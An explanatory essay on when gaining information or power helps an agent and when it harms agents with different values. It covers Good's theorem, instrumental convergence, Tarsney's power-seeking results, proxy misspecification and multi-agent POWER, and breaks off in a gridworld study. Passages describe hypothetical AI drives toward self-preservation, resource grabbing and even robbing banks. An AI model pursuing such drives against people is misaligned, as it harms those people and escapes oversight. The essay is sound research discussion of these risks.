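# When gaining information or capability helps an agent, and when it harms others with different values

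## Why is information or capability normally worth having?

Decision theory studies how an agent with goals should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. Game theory extends this to several agents whose choices affect one another. Both fields treat information and capability as means to an agent's goals. An agent that knows more can choose better actions, and an agent with more money, reach, skill or computing power has more actions to choose from. For an agent alone in the world, these benefits are nearly all that matters. When there are other agents, they can respond to what the first one learns or acquires, and they may gain or lose by it. How they fare depends on how closely their goals match the first agent's, whether they use the same resources, and what deals they will make and keep.

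An agent can be a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program. Its utility function gives each outcome a number that represents how much the agent wants it. When an action could lead to several outcomes, the agent multiplies each outcome's number by its probability and adds up the products. The total is the action's expected utility, and the usual assumption is that the agent takes the action with the highest total. The agent need not be selfish, since someone who wants only that the neighbours eat well also has a utility function. An agent's final goals are the things it wants for their own sake, and its instrumental goals are the things it wants as a means to its final goals. Capability is anything that widens the set of outcomes an agent can bring about.

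A situation is a game when its outcome depends on what several agents do. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. Everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right. In a common-interest game, all the agents receive the same payoff from every outcome. In a constant-sum game, whatever one agent gains, the others lose, as when two heirs divide a fixed sum of money.

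Most pairs of agents fall somewhere between these extremes. The value correlation, written ρ, measures how closely two agents' utilities move together over the possible outcomes. Suppose Ann rates three restaurants 1, 0.5 and 0. If Ben gives them the same ratings, ρ is 1. If he rates them 0, 0.5 and 1, ρ is −1. If he rates them 0, 1 and 0, he still has strong preferences, but ρ is 0 because his ratings have no overall tendency to rise or fall with Ann's.

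### The claim that most goals favour the same means

The best-known statements of the claim come from writing about artificial intelligence. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. These include self-improvement, self-protection and the acquisition of resources, and a system can have them without having a sinister goal. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), from Omohundro's organisation Self-Aware Systems, restates the argument using the example of a robot whose goal is chess. The robot needs computers to run on and would benefit from chess books and tutors, so it develops subgoals of getting more computing power and more money, which it could pursue by breaking into computers and robbing banks.

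Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned the idea into a general thesis, which he called instrumental convergence. He argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because those things would help them reach a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. Even a very modest goal can lead an agent to seek more resources. An agent that has made the 32 paperclips it wanted could still use more resources to check the count repeatedly, and it would keep checking as long as doing so didn't use up anything it cared about.

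*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) disputes the thesis's inference from "useful for many goals" to "likely to be pursued". The claim of usefulness is easier to make precise, and for information there is a proof of it.

### Good's theorem

The theorem states that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent who maximises expected utility. It is named after the statistician I. J. Good, who published his argument in 1967, though *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) also credits L. J. Savage with a demonstration. The proof takes three steps.

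Suppose the agent can choose one of several acts now, or can first learn the answer to some question at no cost and choose afterwards. If it chooses now, it has to commit to a single act whatever the true answer is. The worth of an act is then its average over the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities, and the agent takes the act with the best average:

choosing now = max over acts of [ Σ P(answer) × EU(act, given answer) ]

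If the agent learns first, it can fit the act to the answer. For each answer it takes whichever act is best given that answer, and the average comes last:

learning first = Σ P(answer) × [ max over acts of EU(act, given answer) ]

Let A be the act the agent would have chosen without the information. A is still available after any answer, so the best act given that answer is at least as good as A. Since this holds for every answer, it also holds on average, so the second quantity can't be smaller than the first. It is strictly larger if the agent might receive an answer that would make it prefer another act to A.

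A farmer must choose between sowing maize and barley. A wet year has probability 0.4 and a dry year 0.6. Maize is worth 10 in a wet year and nothing in a dry one; barley is worth 4 in a wet year and 5 in a dry one. Without a forecast, maize has an expected utility of 4 and barley 4.6, so the farmer sows barley. With a perfect forecast, the farmer sows maize in wet years and barley in dry ones, for an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7. The forecast is therefore worth 2.4. Following a forecast that is right 70% of the time in either kind of year still raises expected utility to 5.38. A forecast that is right only 55% of the time is worth nothing, because barley remains slightly better even when the forecast is "wet". But it does no harm either, because the farmer can ignore it and sow barley anyway. The proof relies on this freedom to ignore what one has learned.

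### Where the theorem fails for a lone agent

The assumption that fails most often in practice is that information is free. Knowledge takes time and effort to gather and space to store, and Bostrom notes that an agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little use for knowledge of its own. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain.

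Good's theorem also requires that learning not itself change how much each act is worth. The blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who prefers the novel for its suspense. A free plot summary is available, but reading it would spoil the novel, so the reader rationally declines. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* reports a standard defence from Bayesian lore, that all such supposed exceptions involve a hidden loss from learning and the theorem holds once that loss is counted. This seems right for the crime novel, since reading the summary would take away the suspense.

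The defence has a harder time with another case from *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. A psychologist has worked out which of two boxes you would take if you had no evidence favouring either, and has put a dollar in that one. Someone who saw where the dollar went offers you a note naming the box, and you are 90% confident that the note is right. If you don't read it, you will get the dollar for certain, since whichever box you take is the one the psychologist foresaw. If you read it, you will follow it, and your expected payoff drops to 90 cents. The trouble is that you can't read the note and then ignore it in the way the proof requires. Before choosing, you don't know which box you would have taken, so you can't simply go back to it. (The example assumes causal decision theory, on which an agent judges an act by what the act would bring about.)

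The proof also takes for granted that the agent's later self will choose well by the earlier self's lights. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, describes an agent that wants only paperclips and pays 90 of them to stay ignorant. The set-up goes like this:

- Yesterday a predictor who is never wrong analysed the agent's program. If the prediction was that the agent would hand over one paperclip at stage 2, the predictor awarded it 100 in advance.
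- At stage 1 the agent can pay 90 paperclips, in which case it doesn't find out what the prediction was. If it declines, it finds out.
- At stage 2 it decides whether to hand over the one paperclip.

An agent that knows the prediction has no reason to hand anything over, because the award is already settled. The predictor will have foreseen that it won't, so the agent ends up with nothing. Gallow's agent follows evidential decision theory, so it takes the act it would be most glad to learn it had taken. If it stays ignorant, it hands over the one paperclip, because doing so is good news about the award. It then finishes with 100 − 91 = 9, which is better than nothing, so it pays the 90 at stage 1. An agent that could make a plan and stick to it would decline to pay the 90, hand over the one paperclip even though it knew the prediction, and finish with 99. Whether the free information is worth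 having depends on whether sticking to such a plan is rational, and philosophers disagree about that.

Finally, Good's argument concerns an agent with precise probabilities who learns things for certain. Graves extends it to uncertain evidence, but *Can free evidence be bad?* argues that it does not extend to agents whose beliefs or desires are imprecise, at least on the plausible existing theories of how such agents decide. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow conclude that the advice to look before you leap is slightly wrong even when looking is free. They hold that the sound advice is to make your act depend on the answer to a question, and that looking first is rational only as a way of doing so.

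These exceptions don't affect the theorem for a farmer with a weather forecast. Except when information takes resources to get or spoils an experience such as reading a novel, the theorem fails only if the agent has unusual beliefs or a predictor has set things up according to what the agent was going to do. Although a perfect predictor would be exotic, it isn't unusual for an agent to be partly readable by others, and Bostrom lists the assumption that agents "are not transparent to other agents" among the idealisations behind the standard result.

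### Capability as a set of reachable lotteries

Good's argument is about information. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) builds a framework that also covers capability, which he calls power. His agent faces a decision tree. The agent chooses the branch at some nodes, chance determines it at others, and the tree ends in a finite number of possible outcomes, at least three. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at each choice node it might reach. In a given tree, each strategy produces a lottery, meaning a probability for each outcome. Each position in the tree therefore has a set of lotteries that the agent could reach from there by some strategy, and this set is all that matters to the agent about the position.

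Tarsney wants to know what can be predicted about an agent whose goals are unknown, so he draws its utility function at random from a distribution that has to meet only three conditions. The distribution must not favour any outcome in advance, so swapping the utilities of two outcomes always gives an equally likely function. It must not rule out any range of utility functions. And it must almost never yield an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes, since such an agent would have no goals. A ranking of positions is a convergent instrumental goal if, under every such distribution, the agent tends to take the higher-ranked of two positions. The convergence is weak if the agent is at least as likely to take the higher position as the lower, strict if it is more likely to, and absolute if it takes the higher one with probability 1.

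The simplest way for one position to confer more power than another is for it to make reachable every lottery the other does, and more. Tarsney proves in Proposition 1 that this ranking converges strictly but not absolutely. For example, an agent that can have outcome a or b might be offered a position from which it can have a, b or c. If c is its favourite, it strictly prefers the larger set. Otherwise it is indifferent, and Tarsney has it toss a coin. With no ties among the outcomes, c is the favourite one time in three, so the agent takes the larger set two times in three. The general proof works similarly. For any lottery that only the larger set contains, some utility functions rank it above everything in the smaller set, and still do if changed slightly. These functions therefore have positive total probability. Since no utility function makes the smaller set strictly better, the agent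 is more likely than not to choose the larger one.

Interiority is more demanding, because the larger set must extend past the smaller one in every direction, so that no lottery in the smaller set lies on the larger set's edge. Suppose that from one position the agent can raise any one of three outcomes to a probability of 0.5, with the other two sharing the rest equally, and that from a better position it can raise any one of them to 0.8. The second position gets the agent more of what it wants, whatever that is. By Proposition 2, this ranking converges absolutely. The best lottery the agent could reach from the weaker position always has some room around it inside the larger set, so the agent can shift some probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. This shift would be pointless only if the agent were indifferent among all the outcomes, which the third condition on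 the draw excludes. Tarsney suggests that all-purpose resources such as money, energy or computing power approximate this kind of gain, though he admits that this takes considerable idealisation.

The framework also covers information. An agent that acquires free information can still ignore it, so every lottery it could have reached without the information remains reachable, and others may become reachable too. This is Good's argument applied to the set of reachable lotteries, so it holds whatever the agent wants. Staying alive works in much the same way, because a dead agent has only one lottery left, and a living agent could usually get that lottery by doing nothing.

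Inclusion is an awkward measure of power because it depends on which particular outcomes the agent can reach. Being able to choose between a and b seems to be just as much power as being able to choose between c and d, yet neither set includes the other. Tarsney therefore allows relabelling, so that one position confers more power than another if its set would include the other's after the outcomes had exchanged labels in some way. Proposition 3 shows that this new ranking converges only weakly. In his counterexample, the first option is a fixed lottery giving outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The second option is a choice between two lotteries, one with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If the labels of outcomes 1 and 2 are swapped, the fixed lottery becomes one of the two on offer, so the second option confers strictly more power. But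 an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 will take the first option, an agent with the opposite preference will take the second, and the two preferences are equally likely, so the second option is no more likely to be chosen. Combining relabelling with interiority restores strict convergence, but not absolute convergence.

### How far the ranking reaches

All these rankings leave many pairs of positions uncompared. Proposition 5 shows that no ranking can compare every pair and still be convergent in the required sense.

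The proof compares two kinds of power over ten possible outcomes. In one position, an agent can rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any single outcome to 1/4, leaving the rest at 1/12 each. An agent that is easy to please, with nine perfect outcomes and one worthless one, gets an expected utility of 1 from ruling out the worthless outcome and 11/12 from boosting a perfect one. An agent that is hard to please, with one perfect outcome and nine worthless ones, gets 1/4 from boosting and only 1/9 from ruling out. Which position a random agent will prefer therefore depends on whether the random draw mostly produces agents that are easy to please or hard to please, and Tarsney's three conditions leave that open. One has to know something about where an agent's goals came from to say which position gives it more power,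 in a sense that predicts anything.

The gaps matter much less for absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent can do better than that, whatever its utility function and however hard it is to please. Real agents won't have absolute power, but expected utility changes smoothly as the set of reachable lotteries changes, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney infers that the convergence results predict most about agents with a good chance of gaining such power, unless they expect to do very well without it or would lose a lot by trying. He thinks the results may predict rather little in a world where many agents hold power and even the strongest can't hope to dominate. Seeking power in such a world is usually risky, and it closes off other things an agent might want, such as a quiet life.

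### Is the claim trivial?

Gallow objects to this style of argument because, if "power" means the ability to pursue your ends effectively without giving anything up, power is useful by definition. Birthday candles are also useful if you can get them without giving anything up, but nobody concludes that future machines will collect them. He adds that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him with his goals, but he won't try to become a billionaire because he values the time it would take more than the money.

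Tarsney concedes that Propositions 1 and 2 are elementary but denies that they are empty. Unlike Gallow's imagined definition, his doesn't refer to the agent's own ends. More importantly, the propositions concern expected utility, and an agent will give something up to gain expected utility. In the earlier example, an agent with utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 for the three outcomes expects 0.625 from the position where it can raise an outcome's probability to 0.5, and 0.85 from the one where it can raise it to 0.8. It would accept a risk of up to about 26% of landing in its worst outcome for the chance to move from the first position to the second. Any agent that isn't wholly indifferent will run some risk to get the larger set if that set extends in every direction. If the set is larger only by inclusion, some agents will run a risk to get it and others won't, but none will run a risk to get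 the smaller set.

An agent's willingness to give up something for power answers the charge of triviality better than it answers the billionaire example. It doesn't show that the sacrifice the agent actually faces is small enough to be worth making, and the size of that sacrifice depends on the goals that the theory treats as unknown. Gallow and Tarsney also describe outcomes differently. Gallow lets his agent care about anything, including the route to an outcome, so "reaching b after an afternoon spent acquiring money" and "reaching b directly" are different outcomes. No outcome can then be reached from both branches of a choice, so one branch's set of lotteries can never include the other's, and Propositions 1 and 2 don't apply. Tarsney's relabelled rankings can still apply, and Gallow himself finds that an agent with randomly sampled desires is biased towards choices that give it more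 choices later on. So the two agree on more than their papers' titles suggest, though Gallow denies that this bias amounts to a bias towards resources or power in any ordinary sense.

### The missing agents

Tarsney's trees contain a single agent, so anything another agent might do has to enter as a chance event with a fixed probability. But rivals, customers and partners change their plans when they notice that an agent has gained information. Bostrom recognized this gap in his own thesis. An agent that arrives late may find the accessible resources already taken, and he wrote that when an agent is unsure whether powerful others exist, strategic considerations complicate the convergent reasons in ways not yet fully understood.

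The trees also record only one agent's utility, so they show a gain in power only as a gain. They leave out the facts that determine whether it is also a loss to someone else. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all happen to want mushrooms and green peppers, and they are all so meek that if any one of them proposed something different, the rest would go along with it. By his definition, each of them has absolute power over the pizza, and sharing that power with the others doesn't reduce it. If the friends instead wanted different toppings and refused to give way, one of them could be sure of getting their choice only if the others couldn't prevent it. A friend who sought power over the order would then, to some extent, be taking it from the rest.

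## How does the worth of control depend on who would otherwise hold it?

The friends ordering a pizza lose nothing when one of them takes charge, as long as that person also wants mushrooms and green peppers. If a stranger who loves anchovies would otherwise place the order, they have a good reason to keep it in their own hands. What control is worth to an agent i therefore depends on what would happen if another agent, j, had it instead:

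worth of control to i = (i's expected utility if i chooses) − (i's expected utility if j chooses)

The first term depends on i's own capability. The second depends on how capable j is and on what j wants.

### One choice, two possible choosers

An artificial example shows how the two terms behave. Agents i and j face n options, and one of them will choose for both. Each option has a payoff for i and a payoff for j, both drawn from the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A payoff of 2 therefore beats about 98% of options. The two payoffs from the same option have correlation ρ, and different options are independent. The agent that chooses sees all the payoffs and picks the option with the highest payoff for itself. The number of options represents capability.

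Let m(n) be the payoff that the chooser can expect from the best of n options. It is 0.56 for two options, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives the exact integral, and Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a short formula that comes very close to it:

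m(n) ≈ (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

By this formula, a million options are worth only about 4.87, and an agent with ten options would need nearly 600 to double its expected payoff.

If i chooses, it expects m(n). To find what it expects if j chooses, split i's payoff from an option into a part that follows j's payoff and a remainder:

i's payoff = ρ × (j's payoff) + remainder

With normal payoffs, the remainder averages zero and is independent of j's payoff. Since j looks only at its own payoffs, its choice favours neither high remainders nor low ones, and the remainder of the chosen option still averages zero. The option is worth m(n) to j on average, so it is worth ρ × m(n) to i. The statisticians David and Galambos proved a general version of this result, which Pham (2020), in *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics*, uses to speed up database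 searches. Subtracting gives the worth of control:

worth of control to i = m(n) − ρ × m(n) = (1 − ρ) × m(n)

With ten options, the figures are as follows.

| ρ | i's payoff if i chooses | i's payoff if j chooses | Worth of control to i |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 0 | 1.54 | 0 | 1.54 |
| −0.5 | 1.54 | −0.77 | 2.31 |
| −1 | 1.54 | −1.54 | 3.08 |

When the two agents want exactly the same things, i has no reason to care who chooses. When their values are unrelated, j's favourite is no better or worse for i than an option picked at random, so control is worth as much to i as it would be if the choice were otherwise left to chance. When their values are opposed, control is worth twice as much, because i gets the option it wants and also avoids the one j would have chosen.

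The payoffs in the table are averages, and a single choice can turn out quite differently. At a correlation of 0.5, i expects 0.77 from j's choice, but about one time in five i will get less than 0, the average payoff from a random pick.

The example is symmetrical, so if i takes the choice away from j, i gains (1 − ρ) × m(n) and j loses the same amount. With ten options and a correlation of 0.9, that amount is 0.15. Closer agreement gives the agents less reason to compete for control, but as long as they are equally capable and their values differ at all, each can still gain by taking control at the other's expense.

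### When the other agent is more capable

Now suppose j makes the choice and its options increase from two to ten. Its own expected payoff rises by 1.539 − 0.564 = 0.975. The expected payoff to i changes by 0.975ρ, which is a gain of 0.49 if the correlation ρ is 0.5 and a loss of 0.49 if it is −0.5. If their values are unrelated, i's expected payoff doesn't change. In this example, i should therefore welcome j's new capability only if the correlation is positive.

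Control can even have negative worth. Suppose i can either choose from two options or leave the choice to j, who can choose from ten. i expects 0.564 from choosing and 1.539ρ from leaving the choice to j, so i does better by leaving it to j whenever ρ is above 0.564 / 1.539, or about 0.37. Similarly, a car owner who can't tell one repair from another may do better by leaving the decision to the mechanic than by guessing, even though the mechanic would like a larger bill than the owner would.

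In general, i does better to leave the choice to j if ρ is greater than m(i's options) / m(j's options). If i has two options and j has a hundred, a correlation of about 0.22 is enough. If i has nine options and j has ten, the correlation has to be about 0.97. An agent that is far less capable than another can therefore gain by giving it control even if they share values only loosely. An agent that is nearly as capable should give up control only if the other's values are almost identical to its own. This is consistent with the result that a larger set of options is never worse for a lone agent, because i can't keep control and also have j choose.

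If two agents' goals were picked at random, we should expect very little agreement between them. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses a distance between reward functions, which play the part of utility functions in machine learning. The distance is 0 if two reward functions rank ways of behaving identically, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and 0.5 if they are roughly unrelated. Almost all pairs are about 0.5 apart. Similarly, if two agents rate a hundred outcomes independently, the chance agreements and disagreements mostly cancel, and ρ will typically be within about 0.1 of zero, or within 0.01 for ten thousand outcomes. But the random case is a poor guide to any particular pair, because agents don't usually get their goals by independent random draws. People share needs and upbringings, and designers try to build machines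 that share their goals.

### Where correlation misleads

In the example so far, ρ is all that i needs to know about j's values, because i's payoff follows j's along the same straight line from the worst options to the best. Real preferences may not be so regular. Correlation is an average over all the outcomes, but a capable agent picks an outcome that is extreme by its own standards, where the relationship between the two payoffs may differ from the average.

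Suppose there are a hundred outcomes, which j rates from 1 to 100. Agent i gives the first 99 the same ratings as j does, but it rates j's favourite 0, so that j's best outcome is i's worst. The correlation is still 0.94. Now let j choose from n of the hundred outcomes, selected at random. With probability n/100 they include j's favourite, and i gets 0. Otherwise j takes the best of n outcomes on which the two agents agree, which is worth 100n/(n + 1) on average to both of them. The expected payoff to i is therefore

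n × (100 − n) / (n + 1)

With one option this is 49.5, the same as a random pick. It rises to 65.3 with two options and peaks at 81.9 with nine. It then falls, and by fifty options i does slightly worse than with a random pick. With all hundred, i is certain to get 0. Someone who watched j gain its first few options would conclude that j's capability was good for i, and the high correlation would seem to confirm it.

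*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reports a similar reversal in machine learning. Designers who can't write down their true goal often train a system on a proxy, a stand-in goal that correlates with the true one under ordinary behaviour. In one simulation, a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic among many human drivers. The true goal is a low total commuting time and the proxy is a high average speed. While the cars drive roughly as people do, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. When a learning algorithm optimises average speed, the correlation breaks down and commutes become longer than under ordinary driving. The same happened in simulations of pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and in training a language model on human feedback.

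Laidlaw and colleagues also proved that a suitable penalty prevents this. The penalty applies when the system strays from the situations that ordinary behaviour leads to, and the system's proxy score minus the penalty is then a lower limit on how much it improves the true goal. The stronger the correlation, the smaller the penalty can be. So an agent can learn something from a correlation about how another's choices will affect it, provided that those choices stay close to the conditions under which the correlation was measured.

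Outside those conditions, the harm depends on how large the rare disagreements are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the gap between a true goal and the measure optimised in its place. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. The paper distinguishes a weak version, in which pushing the measure further becomes useless for the true goal, from a strong version, in which it becomes harmful. It proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the gap's distribution, which is how often very large gaps occur. In the normal example such gaps are very rare, so as j gets more options, i keeps gaining ρ times as much as j does. If very large gaps are common enough, the options that score highest for j will mostly be ones with a large gap.

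A better measure than correlation would have to limit the damage in the worst case. *STARC* (2023) shows that EPIC, an earlier correlation-based distance between reward functions, sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on worst-case regret. Regret is what one loses when an agent optimises the wrong reward function. The distances that *STARC* proposes set both limits. Unlike EPIC, they depend on how actions change the environment as well as on the two sets of goals.

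Correlation also depends on which outcomes one counts, and agreement about what to avoid raises ρ without making control less valuable. Suppose that 98 of a hundred outcomes are disasters, which both agents rate 0. Of the other two, i rates A at 10 and B at 6, while j rates A at 6 and B at 10. The correlation is 0.88 over all hundred outcomes, but −1 over A and B, the only two that either agent would choose. Control is worth 4 to each of them, or about 3.5 standard deviations of their ratings. In the normal example, with the same correlation and a hundred options, it would be worth only 0.3 standard deviations.

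### POWER when several agents act

So far only one agent has acted at a time. In most games everyone acts, and what each can achieve depends on what the others are doing. In 2021 Jacob Stavrianos, working under the researcher Alex Turner, proposed a measure for this case. It extends POWER, written in capitals, which Turner had earlier used to measure a single agent's ability to reach whatever goals it might have. In its simplest form,

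POWER = average over possible goals of [ max over actions of reward(action, goal) ]

For example, suppose an agent is equally likely to want a, b or c, and getting what it wants is worth 1. If it can bring about any of the three, its POWER is 1. If it can bring about only a or b, its POWER is 2/3.

In a game, the reward for an action also depends on the other players' strategies. Stavrianos treats each player's goal as a random draw from a distribution that everyone knows. Each player learns its own goal, and all of them then act without seeing what the others have done. To find a player's POWER, hold the other players' strategies fixed, find its best action for each goal it might have, and average the results:

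POWER of i = average over i's goals of [ max over i's actions of i's expected reward, given the others' strategies ]

Player i's actual strategy doesn't appear in this formula, because POWER is what a player could get by playing as well as possible against the others' current strategies. Stavrianos gives the example of a team project. Your POWER is greatest when your teammates do whatever you ask and smallest when they sabotage whatever you attempt. Usually it is somewhere in between, because they have their own aims.

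The theorem concerns constant-sum games. If the players' rewards total c, their POWER adds up to at least c, and to exactly c if and only if their strategies form an equilibrium. A player's POWER is the reward it could expect by playing its best against the others, so it is at least the reward the player actually expects. Adding this up over all players, total POWER is at least the total expected reward, which is c. The two totals are equal only if no player, whatever its goal, could do better against the others, which is what equilibrium means here.

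Matching pennies shows how the sum can exceed the constant. Two players each show heads or tails. The first wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't, so c is 0.

| First player | Second player | First player's POWER | Second player's POWER | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | Randomises | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always heads | Always tails | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Randomises | Randomises | 0 | 0 | 0 |

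In the first row, the second player could win every round by showing tails, so it has a POWER of 1 even though it is randomising and breaks even. The first player faces a random opponent, so it can't expect more than 0. If the first player also starts to randomise, the game reaches its equilibrium and the sum falls to 0. This change doesn't increase the first player's reward or POWER. It only removes the second player's opportunity to exploit the first, which the second player wasn't using.

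Stavrianos takes the theorem to suggest a general principle he calls power-scarcity, which is that in games with several players, one player's gain in POWER tends to come at another's expense. He also suggests that POWER becomes scarcer as agents get smarter and take the opportunities open to them. The first idea is correct for constant-sum games at equilibrium. If a change takes the players from one equilibrium to another, total POWER is c both before and after, so whatever one player gains the others must lose. Before the players reach equilibrium, however, better play can raise total POWER. In the middle row of the table, the second player has noticed that its opponent always shows heads and has started to answer with tails. It now wins every round, yet total POWER has risen from 1 to 2, because the second player has become predictable too.

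### Is the result obvious?

When the post appeared, one reader objected that the theorem formalised something obvious, since not everyone can win a constant-sum game and so better play by one side leaves less for the other. Turner answered that he hadn't believed the theorem at first, and had wrongly expected total POWER to be constant in such games however people played. He also valued having a proof that used the same notion of power as the existing results about single agents. The reader then realised that he had been thinking of POWER as whether a player will win, when it is how well the player could do if everyone else carried on as before, and he became somewhat more enthusiastic.

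Another reader objected that total POWER is higher when people play badly, even though players in a constant-sum game are no better off overall when everyone is incompetent. This reader proposed measuring "useful power", which would count only each player's share of a fixed total. The reply was that this would force the total to be constant when it isn't. For example, two chess beginners each have an easy win available because of the other's mistakes.

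The first objection seems fair about the proof, which needs only the definition of an equilibrium and some addition. But the definition of POWER is useful because it separates what an agent could do from what it does, and the two affect others differently. In the earlier choice among ten options, suppose that i makes the choice and j's values are opposed to i's. If i picks at random, its POWER is already 1.54, because it could pick its favourite, and j's is 0. If i picks its favourite instead, its POWER is still 1.54, but j's drops to −1.54. All the harm to j therefore comes from i using its capability rather than merely having it.

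### Between the two extremes

Stavrianos suspected that games lie on a spectrum from constant-sum to common-interest. In common-interest games, he expected total POWER to equal the sum of what each player could get if all the others did exactly as it wished. He thought a correlation between reward functions might describe the games in between.

The ten-option example gives such a spectrum. When i holds the choice and uses it well, its POWER is 1.54 and j's is 1.54ρ, so the total is 1.54 × (1 + ρ). This total rises steadily from 0 when the agents' values are opposed to 3.08 when they are identical. The relationship is this simple only because one agent makes all the choices. When several agents act, they can settle on a worse outcome even if their goals are identical. Two friends who want to meet, and both prefer the park to the station, may each go to the station because each expects the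 other to be there. This is an equilibrium, but their POWER is lower than it would be if both went to the park. The suspected result for common-interest games therefore holds only if the players also coordinate.

In a follow-up, he and Turner looked for a number that would place any game on the spectrum. Their candidate compares the best total that the players can achieve together with what they would have if each could get its own favourite outcome at once:

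α = (largest total reward in any one outcome) − (sum of each player's largest possible reward)

In a common-interest game, one outcome is best for everyone, so α is 0. In matching pennies, it is 0 − (1 + 1) = −2. It is also −2 in a standard version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects get one year each if both stay silent and two years each if both confess, while a lone confessor goes free and the other gets three. A measure of conflict should give these two games different values, because the suspects can both gain by staying silent together, while the players of matching pennies can never both gain. Stavrianos and Turner attributed the tie to the arbitrary sizes of the payoffs. They also noted that adding one very favourable but implausible outcome, such as a lottery win, could change α drastically. They didn't claim to have found the right measure, and they left open how it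 would connect to the scarcity of POWER.

Part of the difficulty is that how much agents agree is different from how well they play, and later measures try to separate the two. A single correlation is also not enough, for the reasons given above.

### An older dispute about power

Political theorists have long disagreed about whether power is zero-sum, so that one party's gain is always an equal loss to others. *Is Power Zero-sum or Variable-sum?* (Read, 2011) traces the zero-sum view through Thucydides and Machiavelli to present-day scholars of international relations. Robert Gilpin, for example, accepted that two states can both grow richer but held that one state's gain in power is necessarily another's loss. Talcott Parsons and Hannah Arendt developed the fullest alternatives, which Read considers insightful but flawed.

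Much of the dispute depends on how "power" is defined. Thomas Hobbes defined a man's power in *Leviathan* as his "present means, to obtain some future apparent Good", which is close to capability as used here and doesn't require anyone to lose. Elsewhere he wrote that power is only the excess of one man's power over another's, so two rivals can't both gain it. Steven Lukes defined power over people in 1974 as affecting them against their interests, but in 2005 he allowed that it could affect them for better or worse. *Scarcity, Conflict, Desire* (1988), a Harvard dissertation, argues that everyone's power can in principle increase together if power is mainly the capacity to carry out one's intentions rather than control over other people.

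Some goals are competitive in themselves, whatever definitions we use. Hobbes's example was glory, which requires someone else's defeat. The political scientist William Riker acknowledged that rivals in a democracy also have advantages in common, but he proposed to leave these out and study only how to win. In the earlier example, this would mean ignoring the 98 disasters and studying only the two outcomes over which the agents are opposed. Read replies that people have to work to maintain the common advantages. The losers of an election accept the result only if the rules protect their chance of winning later, and he counts creating and keeping such rules as an exercise of power too.

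## Why can agents with unrelated goals still get in each other's way?

Most goals, unlike the wish for glory, don't require anyone else to lose. But people who wish each other no harm still quarrel over land, water and parking spaces because they can't all have them. Rivalry means that one agent's use of a resource, or control of an outcome, leaves less for another.

Suppose two sisters share a house with one spare room. One wants a piano and the other a model railway, and neither cares about the other's hobby. Across the four combinations of having or not having each item, the correlation ρ between the sisters' values is 0. But the room can't hold both items, and neither sister wants to leave it empty. That leaves two combinations, across which ρ is −1. If the house had two spare rooms, neither sister would mind how the other used her room.

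An outcome, like a room, can be rival. In the earlier example with ten options, the chooser had unrelated values and wasn't aiming at anything i disliked, but i still lost the chance to get its own favourite option. Side effects often do harm for this reason. A builder who diverts a stream may have no interest in the farm below, but the farmer has already laid out the fields to suit the stream, so almost any change to it will hurt the farm.

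### Two agents on a grid

Harris and Suo (2022) studied such effects in simulations in *Instrumental convergence*, the last of three linked posts. They used a gridworld, a small board on which two agents can each step to a neighbouring cell or stay still. One agent stands for a human and the other for a powerful AI, though both are simple programs. Each has a reward function that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every joint position, meaning every pair of cells the two agents can occupy. The first experiment used a 3×3 board on which the agents could share a cell, so there were 9 × 9 = 81 joint positions.

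The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a reward function for the human and another for the AI.
2. Let the human learn the best policy for its reward function while the AI moves at random. (A policy is a rule that gives a move for every joint position.)
3. Freeze the human's policy, and let the AI learn the best policy for its own reward function against it.
4. Work out what each agent can expect from every joint position, and average the results over many draws.

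The idea is that humans learned to live in a world without powerful AI, and that such an AI would learn so fast that humans would seem not to be learning at all by comparison.

The measure of success is a version of POWER. For a starting position s,

POWER of the human at s = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [ V_H(s) − R_H(s) ]

POWER of the AI at s = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [ V_A(s) − R_A(s) ]

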